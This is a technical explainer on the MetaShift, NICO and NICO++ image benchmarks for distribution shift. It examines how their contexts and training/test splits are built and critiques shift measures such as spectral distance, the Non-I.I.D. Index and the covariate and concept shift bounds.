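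At the other end, there are 861 images of cows on grass. A researcher who wants the same number of images in all 800 pairs can use at most 50 per pair, or 40,000 of the roughly 164,000 images in the common contexts. These figures describe NICO++ as Zhang and colleagues reported it in 2022, so anyone comparing scores should count the classes and contexts in the downloaded copy.

### What a broad context hides

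Zhang and colleagues made each common context a group of more specific ones, so that the same contexts would suit tigers, lemons and trucks. "Water", for example, includes swimming, being in a pool and being in a river.

Images in the dog(water) context can look very different from each other. A swimming dog may show only its head, while a dog standing in a shallow river shows its whole body. If a classifier does badly on dog(water), the cause may be the water around the dog or that most of the dog is hidden.

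The score also depends on the mix of photographs within a context. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of the dogs standing in a river and 50% of the swimming ones. Its accuracy on dog(water) would be 82% if a fifth of the dogs were swimming, but 58% if four-fifths were. Another class might have a quite different mix, so comparing two classes "in water" can amount to comparing swimming with standing. The label "water" covers both, so a researcher who wants to separate them has to look at the photographs again. NICO's narrower phrases are only slightly better, since dog(in water) also includes both standing and swimming dogs.

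The common contexts also overlap, but each image has only one context label. Grass, sand and rock are usually outdoors, and a photograph of a dog in a river may have been taken in autumn. Lions are nearly always outdoors, but only 50 lion photographs are under "outdoor", compared with 460 under "grass", so "outdoor" must have a narrower meaning than usual. Zhang and colleagues say that the common contexts cover nature, season, humanity and illumination, so "outdoor" may refer mainly to streets, yards and other places where people live.

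"Outdoor" isn't an easy context. In one NICO++ experiment, a classifier trained on grass, water, rock, autumn, indoor and dim scored 73.3% on "outdoor" and 81.0% on "sand". Going by the names alone, one would probably expect the opposite, because the grass, water and rock images already include many outdoor scenes.

### When a context changes the class

The ten contexts specific to each class can be attributes, backgrounds, camera angles or accompanying objects. Zhang and colleagues required them to differ from the common contexts and tried to balance these types. As in NICO, some contexts change the setting and others change the object.

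Some context labels name things outside the category. The contexts for bears are lying, in cage, brown, polar bear, black, wombat, roaring, sitting, panda and teddy bear. Teddy bears are toys, and wombats are marsupials, so a classifier that correctly does not label wombats as bears would be marked wrong on all 119 wombat photographs. One of the contexts for helicopters is "clipart", with 30 images, although the paper describes the collection as real-world photographs.

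These cases make up a small part of NICO++, and experiments that use only the common contexts avoid them. Researchers who use all 20 contexts should first read the list for each class, because an error on bear(wombat) doesn't show whether the classifier relies on backgrounds.

### Searching for contexts and reading them from annotations

The three datasets differ in size and in how thoroughly they label each photograph:

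| | MetaShift | NICO | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the photographs come from | Visual Genome | Google and Bing | mostly image search |
| Classes | 410 | 19 | 80 |
| Pairs of class and context | 12,868 | 188 | 1,600 |
| Average images per pair | 200 | about 129 | about 145 |
| Photographs | at most 113,018 | 24,214 | 232,400 |
| Contexts per photograph | about 23 | usually 1 | 1 |

MetaShift's main advantage is its number of contexts. Once a collection has scene graphs, a program can sort it by thousands of tags and place each photograph in many contexts. A builder who relies on image search has to collect and check photographs for each context separately. For NICO++, two annotators had to judge each of a million images, making more than two million decisions, or almost nine for every photograph they kept. At three seconds per decision, this would take about 1,700 hours. MetaShift avoided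 this work only because Visual Genome's workers had already described the images.

Image search gives a dataset's builders more control over rare combinations. NICO has 69 photographs of elephants on snow, while a general collection the size of MetaShift might not have enough to pass MetaShift's threshold of 25. Search also makes it easier to balance the number of images across contexts. NICO's dog contexts range from 87 to 280 images, whereas the size of a MetaShift subset depends on what people photographed and mentioned. But NICO's builders chose how many images to include, so its counts can't be used to estimate how often dogs and snow occur together outside the dataset.

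The label on a photograph in NICO's dog(on snow) is probably more reliable than a MetaShift tag, because someone has checked that the photograph shows a dog on snow. But a missing label is even weaker evidence that a context is absent than it is in MetaShift. If a photograph is in dog(running), nobody has recorded whether it shows snow.

Search engines also tend to return typical pictures. They rely heavily on the words that accompany an image, and people tend to write "dog on snow" when the snow is worth mentioning, so the top results are likely to show a clearly visible dog and plenty of snow. A photograph of a dog on a pavement with some slush in the corner shows a common winter scene, but it probably has a different caption or none. Screening by hand can't recover such pictures because it only removes images from the results.

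This could distort scores in either direction. Prominent snow gives the classifier a strong clue in training and a strong distraction in the test, so accuracy may fall more than it would with everyday photographs. A prominent dog is easier to recognize in any setting, which would make the drop smaller.

He and colleagues would probably dispute that their pictures are typical, since they describe them as mostly "non-iconic", with rich surroundings and unusual viewpoints. They report that, by their Non-I.I.D. Index, training and test images differ more in even a random split of NICO than in ImageNet. That suggests the photographs are varied, but a varied set of top results can still leave out ordinary pictures. A more direct test would be to run an object detector on the dogs in NICO and in MetaShift and compare how much of the frame they fill.

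Unusual combinations have the opposite problem, because there may be no ordinary pictures of them. Many photographs of elephants on snow were presumably taken in zoos, so they may also contain fences, walls and visitors. A classifier that fails on these photographs may fail because of the fences rather than the snow that the searchers asked for.

Nobody can repeat the searches exactly, because search engines change their rankings, pages disappear, and the same phrases would now probably return some computer-generated pictures. A researcher with the scene graphs can rebuild MetaShift with a different threshold or set of tags, but adding a context to NICO requires new photographs, which may also differ from the old ones in age, quality and source.

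## Making training and test sets from contexts

After sorting photographs by context, a researcher still has to decide which contexts go into training, how many images to take from each, and which contexts the other classes appear in. The last decision determines whether a context becomes a misleading clue. When most of the dogs in a training set are on snow, snow helps a classifier recognize them if no other animals are on snow, but not if most of the cats, cows and horses are too.

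### Dogs and snow in NICO's four settings

He and colleagues describe four ways of dividing NICO, from a random split to one meant to confuse the classifier. Each starts with one class and then adds images of the other classes. With dogs as the class and snow as one of their ten contexts, the settings look like this:

| Setting | Dogs in training | Dogs in the test | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
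| Minimum bias | random sample | random sample of the rest | random in both |
| Proportional bias | all ten contexts, snow most common | all ten contexts, in other proportions | random in both |
| Compositional bias | some contexts, without snow | all ten contexts | no fixed rule |
| Adversarial bias | some contexts, without snow | all ten contexts | on snow in training, elsewhere in the test |

The minimum bias split serves as a baseline for the others. He et al. drew 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images of animals this way, and a small network classified only 49.6% of the test images correctly, so a low score on a harder split doesn't by itself show that the contexts caused it.

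Proportional bias is a subpopulation shift. He and colleagues let one context dominate and describe its strength by the *dominant ratio*:

$$\text{dominant ratio}=\frac{N_{\text{dominant}}}{N_{\text{minor}}}$$

Here N_dominant is the number of images in the dominant context, and N_minor is the average number in each of the others. At the 5:1 ratio used in their experiments, the dominant context can still hold a minority of the images. With 150 dogs on snow and 30 in each of the nine other contexts, for example, only 150 of the 420 dogs (36%) are on snow. In general, with k contexts and a ratio of r:1, the dominant context's share is r/(r + k − 1). For 99% of the dogs to be on snow, the ratio would have to be 891:1.

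How much a classifier can learn from the snow in the dog images depends on the other animals. Eight of them also have the context "on snow". If each contributes 30 snow images, dogs make up 150 of the 390 snow images, or 38%. With only 30 dogs on snow, they would make up 11%. Their share would also be 11% if snow dominated all nine classes equally, and snow would then be common without indicating any one animal. He and colleagues choose the dominant context at random for each class, so it usually does become a clue to the class.

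In the compositional setting, the dogs in training might come from seven contexts while the test covers all ten. If the test has equal numbers from each, 70% of its dogs are in familiar contexts, so the average score mostly reflects performance on those. He and colleagues also ran a stricter version, domain generalization in the full sense, in which they trained on seven contexts, with one dominant, and tested only on the other three.

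The adversarial setting uses the other animals to make the test harder. For example, the training set has cats and horses on snow but no dogs on snow, and the test set has dogs on snow. He et al. call snow a *confounding context* for dogs. They also tend to take the other animals' test images from contexts where the training set had dogs. A classifier might learn to associate grass with dogs and snow with other animals, and then be tested on dogs on snow and cats on grass.

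A compositional split can be mildly adversarial by accident. About 7% of NICO's photographs of animals other than dogs (829 images) show them on snow. A random sample of these photographs will include some on snow, so if the training set has no dogs on snow, snow becomes a weak sign that the animal isn't a dog. A researcher who only wants to know how a classifier handles a new context should remove the snow images of every animal from training.

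### NICO++'s "random" and "compositional" splits

Zhang and colleagues made two splits of NICO++ in which different classes can have different training contexts. For the "random" split, they chose contexts rather than individual images at random. The "compositional" split differs from NICO's compositional setting because a class never appears in its test contexts during training.

In the random split, each class gets two dominant contexts from the ten common ones. Of its 18 remaining contexts, 12 become minor training contexts and six become test contexts. Zhang and colleagues train on all the images from the dominant contexts and 50 from each minor one, and test on 50 from each test context.

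This split can create spurious correlations. Suppose grass is a dominant context for dogs and a test context for lions. The classifier is trained on many images of dogs on grass and none of lions on grass, then tested on lions on grass. If the contexts are chosen independently for each class, a common context like grass will on average be dominant for 16 of the 80 classes, minor for about 43, and a test context for about 21. For each of those 21 classes, every training photograph with grass shows a different class, as in NICO's adversarial setting.

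For the compositional split, Zhang and colleagues reserve four contexts for training and share the other 16 between training and test. Each class gets two of the reserved contexts as its dominant ones, 12 of the shared contexts as minor ones for training, and the remaining four for the test. If grass is one of the reserved contexts, a classifier may still learn to associate grass with dogs, but no test photograph comes from the grass context, so this mistake can't lower its test accuracy much.

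Zhang and colleagues conclude that this split has no spurious correlations between dominant contexts and labels. That is right, but weaker correlations can remain in other contexts. If winter is a shared context, it may be a minor context for dogs and a test context for lions, so the training set has 50 images of dogs in winter and none of lions in winter. Ordinary training scored 74.2% on the random split and 78.0% on the compositional one. This fits the idea that strong spurious correlations do some harm, although the test contexts also differ.

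How much the dominant context outnumbers the others also varies between classes, because Zhang and colleagues use every image in a dominant context. Cows on grass, with 861 images, would outnumber each minor context of 50 images by about 17 to 1. Sharks in autumn, with only 50 images, wouldn't outnumber a minor context. NICO's dominant ratio avoids this variation by fixing the proportion.

### Indoor and outdoor cats and dogs

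MetaShift's best-known split is Liang and Zou's test with indoor and outdoor cats and dogs. Its minority groups, outdoor cats and indoor dogs, together make up 12%, 6% or 1% of the 1,700 training images:

| Minority share | Majority images | Minority images | Training accuracy from the setting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,496 | 204 | 88% |
| 6% | 1,598 | 102 | 94% |
| 1% | 1,683 | 17 | 99% |

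All three versions use the same test set of 576 images, in which half of the cats and half of the dogs are indoors. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, each group has 144 images, and a classifier that uses only the setting would be 50% accurate.

The script that builds this split has a setting for the number of minority images, so users can choose other strengths. According to MetaShift's *Getting Started* page, the script produces two versions. The "mixed" version has the proportions above, so users can repeat the experiment. The "unmixed" version has all the images from the four groups in separate folders, so users can set the proportions themselves.

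*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the unmixed version for SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. The groups are defined by animal and background, with cats more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. The split has 2,276 images for training, 349 for validation (choosing a method's settings) and 874 for testing. The training groups range from 196 to 789 images, so the rarest combination is much better represented than in Liang and Zou's hardest version.

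Liang and Zou's 1,700 training images and 576 test images also add up to 2,276, apparently by coincidence. SubpopBench's three parts total 3,499 images and hold almost exactly 65%, 10% and 25% of them, which suggests that Yang and colleagues pooled the four groups and divided them at random.

### Different splits under one name

Other researchers use the name "MetaShift" for a different task. *Discover and Cure* (2023) trains on images of cats on sofas (231) or beds (380) and dogs with benches (145) or bikes (367). It tests on images of cats (201) and dogs (259), all with shelves. *HSFM* (2026) and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) use this split with the same numbers.

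It resembles one of Liang and Zou's own tests, but they used 400 training images and tested only on 129 dogs with shelves. *Discover and Cure* has 306, counting the validation set, so even dog(shelf) doesn't always refer to the same photographs.

A score labelled "MetaShift" is hard to interpret without knowing the split. Consider a classifier that calls an animal a cat if it is indoors or near furniture and a dog otherwise. Its average accuracy would vary widely:

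| Split | Training images | Test images | Average accuracy from the setting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, dogs with shelves | 400 | 129 | 0% |
| *Discover and Cure*, cats and dogs with shelves | 1,123 | 460 | 44% |
| Liang and Zou, indoor/outdoor | 1,700 | 576 | 50% |
| SubpopBench, indoor/outdoor | 2,276 | 874 | about 69% |

The last figure assumes that SubpopBench's test set has the same proportions as its training set. Worst-group accuracy would be 0% in every row, so using it removes this difference between the splits. But the splits would still differ in the number of training images and in whether the test contexts are new, so methods can only be ranked using results from the same split.

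The name "NICO++" also refers to more than one dataset. SubpopBench uses a version with 60 classes, six common contexts and 62,657 training images. Yang and colleagues set aside 25 images of each pair of class and context for validation and 50 for testing. Pairs with fewer than 75 images don't appear in training, so the pairs that are new at test time are the ones with few images. *Breaking Spurious Correlations* uses a version with only two classes, foxes and wolves, and 2,006 training images.

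### Keeping the comparison fair

Because MetaShift's subsets overlap, a classifier trained on one subset and tested on another may be tested on some of the photographs it was trained on. Liang and Zou therefore remove any test images from the training set. A photograph with both a cat and a dog can be labeled as either, so it seems safest to leave such photographs out too.

Removing shared images can make the training set much smaller. *A^2* (2026) describes a split called MetaShift Animals, which divides the contexts of each of eight animals equally between training and test. After shared images were removed, the split had 3,690 training images and 10,829 test images.

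A photograph stays in this training set only if none of its contexts is on the test side. If each context is equally likely to go to either side, a photograph with one context has a 50% chance of staying, and one with three contexts has a 12.5% chance. The photographs that stay tend to have few tags, either because they show little besides the animal or because the annotators mentioned less, so the training and test images differ in clutter as well as context. Choosing only two or three contexts per class, as Liang and Zou do, reduces the overlap, so fewer images are lost.

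Leakage can also come through the validation set. In *Discover and Cure*'s split, the 81 validation images show cats and dogs with shelves, like the test images. Using them to choose a method's settings uses information about the test context, even though no photograph is in both sets. The fox and wolf split has the same weakness because its validation and test images come from the same two contexts, "autumn" and "dim".

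The size of the training set should also stay fixed. Otherwise a model may score lower on a harder split simply because it had fewer training images. He et al. keep the size constant when they vary NICO's contexts, and Liang and Zou do the same in each of their experiments.

With the total number of training images fixed, lowering the minority share in the indoor/outdoor split from 12% to 1% also reduces the number of minority images from 204 to 17. A low score on outdoor cats could then mean that the classifier relies on the setting, or that it has seen too few outdoor cats to recognize new ones. Training on 142 images, 17 of them from the minority groups, would be one way to separate these explanations, because that set has as few minority images as the hardest version but keeps their share at 12%.

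With so few minority images, labelling errors matter more. *SwordBench* (2026) left MetaShift out of its comparison because a manual check of the cat and dog images found several without the animal or object named in their labels. It gives no error rate, so the problem may be small overall. But two mislabelled images among 17 would be 12% of the minority data. A person can check 17 images in a few minutes.

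It also helps to change only one class at a time. In the four tasks that Liang and Zou grade by distance, they keep the test images and one class's training images fixed and vary only the other class's training contexts. In a ten-animal version of the cat and dog task, they again change only the dogs' contexts, so changes to the other nine animals can't explain a drop in accuracy. In the indoor/outdoor experiment, they have to vary both cats and dogs because each has a minority group. In the ten-animal version of that experiment, they keep the other eight animals fixed and test only on cats and dogs.

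Changing the training contexts of only one class still changes how strongly context correlates with class. When the training dogs appear with cabinets and beds, they share beds with the training cats, so a bed is weak evidence of which animal is in the picture. When the dogs appear with boats and surfboards, context separates the two animals almost perfectly. This moves the dogs' contexts further from the test context, but it also strengthens the correlation between context and animal, which in NICO's terms makes the split more adversarial.

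### Whether the correlation is natural

Liang and Zou call the correlation between setting and animal natural, both in their paper and on MetaShift's *Applications* page. Its direction surely is, since people photograph cats indoors more often than dogs. But Liang and Zou chose its strength. They put only 17 photographs of outdoor cats and indoor dogs in the training set, although they had plenty more, including the 288 in the balanced test set.

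Nobody seems to have published the proportions for Visual Genome directly, but the unmixed version is a reasonable substitute because it keeps all the images of each group. Yang and colleagues give sizes for only the largest and smallest groups, 789 and 196 images. They also report that the shares of the two animals differ by 13 percentage points and the shares of the two settings by 14. The other two groups must therefore have about 784 and 507 images. If the smallest group is outdoor cats, which seems likely, about 80% of the cats are indoors and about 61% of the dogs are outdoors.

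The two minority groups together make up about 31% of the images in the collection, so majority images outnumber minority images by a little more than 2 to 1. Liang and Zou made the correlation much stronger, with a ratio of about 7 to 1 in their mildest version and 99 to 1 in their hardest. At the unfiltered proportions, the 1,683 majority images in the hardest version would come with about 750 minority images instead of 17.

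The 31% describes photographs that people chose to post on Flickr and that carry a label for the setting, not pets in general. The hardest version is a poor model of the collection it came from. It isn't absurd as a model of some other real dataset, because correlations as strong as 99 to 1 occur elsewhere, as with skis and people in COCO-Stuff.

The best defence of the design is that researchers need to control the strength of the shift in an experiment. Unfiltered photographs provide only one strength, and a low score on outdoor cats could have many causes, such as small or half-hidden animals. If the researcher changes the minority share but keeps the test images and the training size the same, a change in the score must come from the training mixture or from chance. He et al. make a similar argument about ImageNet. They built three datasets from the same ten animals but with different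 breeds or subtypes, and the difference between training and test images of the same animal varied across the datasets. They argue that researchers can't compare methods fairly without a way to set that difference.

The effect of an exaggerated correlation is also easier to detect. With 144 test images in a group and an accuracy of around 70%, the standard error is nearly four percentage points, which could hide a small effect.

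This defence is sound if the question is whether a correlation harms a classifier, and whether a stronger correlation harms it more. It doesn't justify using the score at 99 to 1 to estimate how well a classifier trained on ordinary pet photographs would do. For that, a researcher could add a fourth version of the training set with the unfiltered proportions, about 525 minority images out of 1,700, and use the same test set. The collection probably has just enough outdoor cats to do this.

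## Measuring the distance between contexts

Testing on dogs with shelves seems like a milder shift after training on dogs with beds than after training on dogs with surfboards, but grading splits by severity requires a numerical measure. The MetaShift, NICO and NICO++ papers each propose one. MetaShift's measure uses only the tags, NICO's uses the features of a trained network, and NICO++'s uses the predictions of trained networks. The three measures can give conflicting results for the same split.

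### Spectral distance: positions in the meta-graph

The overlap coefficient compares only two contexts at a time. Cat photographs with faucets may share no images with those showing windows or those showing grass. Both overlaps are then 0, even though a window is more likely than grass to be near a faucet. Liang and Zou therefore use the whole meta-graph to give each context a position, with strongly linked contexts close together, and measure the straight-line distance between positions.

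Let A_ij be the weight of the edge between contexts i and j, and let X_i be the position of context i, a list of K coordinates. The positions solve

$$\min_{X}\;\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert X_i-X_j\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad X^\top\mathbf{1}=0,\;\; X^\top X=I_K$$

The sum is large when a heavy edge connects two distant contexts. Without the constraints, putting every context at the same point would make the sum zero. The first constraint centres the positions. The second makes the squares of each coordinate, taken over all contexts, add up to 1, and stops one coordinate from repeating another.

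The solution comes from the graph's *Laplacian matrix*, L = D − A, where D has the total edge weight of each context on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers v, one per context, that satisfies Lv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and in a connected graph its eigenvector gives every context the same number, so it cannot distinguish them. The eigenvectors with the next K smallest eigenvalues each supply one coordinate per context.

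Take four contexts in a chain, with weights of 0.8 between faucet and sink, 0.2 between sink and window, and 0.8 between window and grass:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8&0&0\\-0.8&1.0&-0.2&0\\0&-0.2&1.0&-0.8\\0&0&-0.8&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The first useful eigenvector is about (0.557, 0.435, −0.435, −0.557), with an eigenvalue of 0.175. On this coordinate, the faucet is 0.12 from the sink, 0.99 from the window and 1.11 from the grass. Faucet and grass share no images, but the chain between them still determines their distance. Counting each edge once, the sum for these positions is 0.8 × 0.12² + 0.2 × 0.87² + 0.8 × 0.12², which equals the eigenvalue. Placing the contexts alternately at 0.5 and −0.5 would give 1.8.

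The distances depend heavily on K, which Liang and Zou don't report. In this small graph, a second coordinate changes the order:

| Pair | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faucet and sink | 0.12 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| Faucet and window | 0.99 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Faucet and grass | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.41 |

With three coordinates, every pair of contexts is equally far apart, so the distance no longer distinguishes between pairs. Real meta-graphs have about 31 contexts on average, so using only a few coordinates would be less of a problem there. Still, anyone computing new distances has to choose K and should report it.

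### A scale that doesn't match the formula

The last column also shows the largest distance the formula allows, which is √2, or about 1.414. Every pair in any such graph is exactly this far apart when all the coordinates are used, and adding a coordinate never reduces a distance. Liang and Zou place a merged subset such as dog(boat + surfboard) at the average of its parts, weighted by their sizes, and averaging can't raise a distance above this limit. But four of the 16 distances they report are above it, at 1.42, 1.43, 1.44 and 1.52.

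Their calculation must therefore differ from the printed formula. They may have rescaled each context's position to length 1, which would allow distances up to 2. The spectral embedding in scikit-network, a library for analysing graphs, does this by default (*Source code for sknetwork.embedding.spectral*), though that doesn't show that they used it. MetaShift's *Getting Started* page doesn't explain the scaling, and the MetaShift script from Hugging Face (2022) builds the subsets without computing distances. Before adding new distances to the published ones, a researcher should first try to reproduce a published value, such as the 1.43 between dog(boat + surfboard) and dog(shelf).

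Distances for different classes may not be comparable, because each class has its own graph. Under the printed formula, the average squared distance between two of a class's n contexts is 2K/(n − 1). A typical distance in a class with 41 contexts is therefore half as large as in a class with 11, regardless of the photographs. Rescaling every position to length 1 would remove this effect, but the graphs would still have different links. The mildest shifts for dogs and for horses may therefore not be equally mild, even though both have a distance of 0.44.

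The cutoff for weak edges can also affect the distances. If the overlap between sink and window fell below 0.1, Liang and Zou's example cutoff, the chain would break into two pieces. According to the manual page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.manifold.spectral_embedding*, another common implementation, the first eigenvectors of such a graph separate its pieces. Faucet and sink would both be at 0.5, and window and grass at −0.5. The distance from faucet to grass would fall from 1.11 to 1.00, even though the two would no longer be connected.

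Averaging merged subsets can also give odd results. In the chain, a training set of cats with faucets is 0.12 from a test set of cats with sinks. If a researcher adds the same number of cats on grass, the average position moves to 0 and the distance rises to 0.44. But the training set still contains all the faucet photographs, so it has presumably lost nothing that helps the classifier recognize cats with sinks.

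The distance calculation doesn't use pixels. Blurring every test photograph would leave the distance between two sets of dog photographs unchanged. Replacing the training photographs of cats on sofas with photographs of cats on surfboards would also leave it unchanged, even though a surfboard would then be a weaker clue to which animal is in the photograph.

Liang and Zou plot the positions for cats and find that similar contexts are close together, which they take as evidence that the positions are sensible. However, the colours in the plot come from the Louvain communities, which they computed from the same graph. The plot therefore shows that two methods agree about the tags, but one would have to compare the photographs themselves to know whether they look alike.

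### The Non-I.I.D. Index: differences between average features

He and colleagues measure shift from the images. They run the training and test images of a class C through a network g, which turns each image into a list of numbers called *features*. The *Non-I.I.D. Index* (NI) compares the averages:

$$\mathrm{NI}(C)=\left\lVert\frac{\overline{g(X^C_{\text{train}})}-\overline{g(X^C_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma\big(g(X^C)\big)}\right\rVert_2$$

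The bars denote averages over images, and σ is the standard deviation of each feature over the training and test images together. The double lines denote the length of the resulting vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

For example, suppose there are two features, each with a standard deviation of 5. The first averages 6 on the training dogs and 3 on the test dogs, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. The second averages 2 and 6, a difference of −0.8. NI is then √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.

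NI needs a trained network and images from both the training and test sets, but no scene graphs, so it works on any collection of labelled images. However, it only compares averages, so it can miss some shifts. If half of the test dogs were brighter than the training dogs and the other half were darker by the same amount, a brightness feature would have the same average in both sets and would add nothing to NI.

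### Why a random split scores 3.85

A random split should have an NI close to zero, since its two sides differ only by chance. For NICO, He and colleagues report an average NI of 3.85 for animals and 3.20 for vehicles.

To see how much chance can contribute, consider a class with 800 training and 200 test images, about the average for the animals. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1, its average over 800 images has a variance of 1/800, and its average over 200 has a variance of 1/200. The variance of the difference is the sum of these, 0.00625. With p features, chance alone gives an NI of about

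$$\sqrt{p\left(\frac{1}{800}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}\approx 0.079\sqrt{p}$$

For 50 features this is 0.56. The layer would need about 2,400 features for chance to give 3.85.

Even a layer that wide couldn't explain why He and colleagues got a much higher NI on NICO than on ImageNet with the same type of network. ImageNet usually has about 1,300 training images and 50 test images per class, and a test set that small would give a chance level of about 0.144√p, almost twice NICO's. If chance were the main cause, ImageNet should have had the higher NI.

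He and colleagues attribute the high value to NICO's varied, "non-iconic" photographs. Variety can't be the direct cause, because it also increases the features' standard deviations, and NI divides by those. If the features don't depend on which images were used for training, a random split gives an NI near the chance level no matter how varied the photographs are.

More likely, the features do depend on the split, because the network learned them from the training half. It classified only about half of the test animals correctly, and it probably did much better on the animals it was trained on. A feature may be high for nearly all the training dogs but for only some of the new ones, and its average will then differ between the two sets even if they have exactly the same mix of contexts. Variety may still contribute indirectly, if varied photographs make it harder for the network to learn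 features that also work on new images.

This would be easy to test. The random split uses 10,000 of NICO's roughly 12,800 animal photographs. A researcher could run the remaining 2,800 through the same network and compute NI between them and the test images. The network wasn't trained on either set, so if 3.85 mostly reflects fitting, the new value should be close to the chance level, about 0.65 for 50 features. If it stayed near 3.85, there would be some other problem, perhaps that the sets weren't random samples.

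Until someone does this, the best zero point for NI is its value on a random split of the same collection with the same number of images. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) found a similar baseline on Colored MNIST. NI was 0.39 when the colours followed the same rule in training and test, and 1.40 when they reversed the association between colour and digit.

He et al. say that NI depends on the network, and recommend using it to follow trends with a fixed network. In their experiments, they keep the network's structure fixed but apparently retrain it for each split, so some of the change in NI between splits may come from the newly learned features rather than the new contexts.

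### Covariate shift and concept shift in NICO++

Zhang and colleagues measure two changes separately. *Covariate shift* is a change in how often different kinds of images occur, such as more pictures of dogs in snow. *Concept shift* is a change in how images map to labels, as when the same picture of a wombat is labeled a bear in the test set but not in the training set.

They measure covariate shift by the *discrepancy distance*. Let L_D(h₁, h₂) be the average loss between the answers of two classifiers on images from a distribution D. With the simplest loss, which is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree, L_D is how often the classifiers disagree. The discrepancy distance is the largest change in disagreement that any pair of classifiers from a set H can show:

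$$\mathrm{disc}(D_{\text{tr}},D_{\text{te}})=\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\big|L_{D_{\text{tr}}}(h_1,h_2)-L_{D_{\text{te}}}(h_1,h_2)\big|$$

If two classifiers disagree on 10% of the training images and 45% of the test images, the distance is at least 0.35, and it is larger if another pair shows a bigger change. The distance is computed without the correct labels, so it measures only a change in the images.

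When H contains every possible classifier and the loss is at most 1, the distance has a simpler form:

$$M_{\text{cov}}=\frac{1}{2}\int\big|p_{\text{tr}}(x)-p_{\text{te}}(x)\big|\,dx$$

Here p_tr(x) and p_te(x) are the probability densities of image x in training and test. Suppose 80% of training images show grass and 20% show snow, the test set has the reverse, and the photographs are otherwise alike. The result is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If training and test have no possible image in common, the result is 1, the maximum.

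By that standard, any split with entirely new contexts should score close to 1. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for NICO++ is only 0.338, because they can't search through every classifier. Instead, they train two networks together, for 20 passes through the data, to disagree more on one set than on the other. (The paper prints the two training objectives identically, presumably by mistake, since one should have its sign reversed.) Longer training or a larger network might produce a pair whose disagreement differs more between the sets, so the estimate depends on the search as well as the photographs.

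For concept shift, let f_tr and f_te be the correct labelling rules in training and test. The rules may disagree on more images in one set than in the other, so there are two versions:

$$M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}}=\min\{L_{\text{tr}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}}),\,L_{\text{te}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}})\},\qquad M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}}=\max\{L_{\text{tr}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}}),\,L_{\text{te}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}})\}$$

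If the rules disagree only about wombats, and wombats are 2% of the training images and 10% of the test images, the values are 0.02 and 0.10.

### Two bounds on the test error

Zhang and colleagues use these quantities to bound the test error ε_te of any classifier h in H, given its training error ε_tr:

$$M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}}-M_{\text{cov}}-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{te}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}(h)+M_{\text{cov}}+M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}}$$

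The test error is at most the training error plus the covariate shift plus the smaller concept shift, and at least the larger concept shift minus both the covariate shift and the training error. Both bounds require that H contains the two labelling rules, and that the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

The upper bound takes two steps. First, going from training to test images changes how often h disagrees with f_tr by at most the discrepancy distance. Second, replacing f_tr with f_te as the standard adds at most the disagreement between the two rules on the test images. Reversing the steps gives their disagreement on the training images instead, so the bound can use the smaller of the two disagreements. The lower bound uses the same steps but subtracts these terms instead of adding them.

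Zhang and colleagues estimated the quantities for NICO++ and several older collections, including PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They used two random domains for training and two for testing in each. The last two rows below insert their estimates into the bounds for a classifier with no training errors:

| | NICO++ | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.338 (± 0.031) | 0.325 (± 0.053) |
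| Concept shift, smaller version | 0.152 (± 0.034) | 0.434 (± 0.023) |
| Concept shift, larger version | 0.192 (± 0.040) | 0.537 (± 0.054) |
| Highest possible test error | 49.0% | 75.9% |
| Lowest possible test error | 0% | 21.2% |

The NICO++ paper concludes that NICO++ is the better benchmark because a good test should have a large change in the images (covariate shift) and a small change in the labelling rule (concept shift). If the images change too little, the task is too easy, and if the labelling rule changes too much, the task can't be solved from the training data. This principle is sound, but the two collections' covariate shifts are too close to separate, so the case for NICO++ depends on its smaller concept shift.

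But the true value of PACS's concept shift should be close to zero, because the labels mean the same thing throughout the collection. A sketch of a dog is labelled "dog", just as a photograph of one is.

Zhang and colleagues can't observe the labelling rules f_tr and f_te, so they replace them with two networks, one trained on the training domains and the other on the test domains. If the second network labels every test image correctly, the two networks disagree exactly where the first is wrong, and the measured concept shift on the test images is the first network's test error. A network that learned from photographs and fails on sketches would therefore produce a large measured concept shift even though the correct labels never changed.

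That makes the lower bound partly circular, because it is a limit on error rates calculated from an error rate. Ye and colleagues got an average test accuracy of 81.5% on PACS with ordinary training, and the resulting error of 18.5% is below the supposed minimum of 21.2%. This doesn't strictly contradict the estimate, because they trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. They also started from a network trained on ImageNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Repeating the concept shift estimate with pretrained networks would be a good check. The labels would stay the same, so if the estimate fell sharply, the original value must have reflected a failure to generalize.

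For NICO++ the formula gives a minimum error of −14.6%, which is no restriction because error can't be negative. This leaves open whether a model can come close to the best possible performance, though Zhang and colleagues take it to mean that the domains have enough in common for one to do so. The bound only limits how low the error can be, so a larger covariate shift lowers the bound without making good performance any easier to reach.

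### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues define separate quantities for new contexts and for familiar contexts that have become misleading, which neither of these measures nor NI distinguishes. *Diversity shift* comes from features that occur in only one of the two sets, such as shelves that appear only in the test set. *Correlation shift* comes from features that occur in both sets but go with different labels in each. Both quantities include only features that don't determine the class, such as the background.

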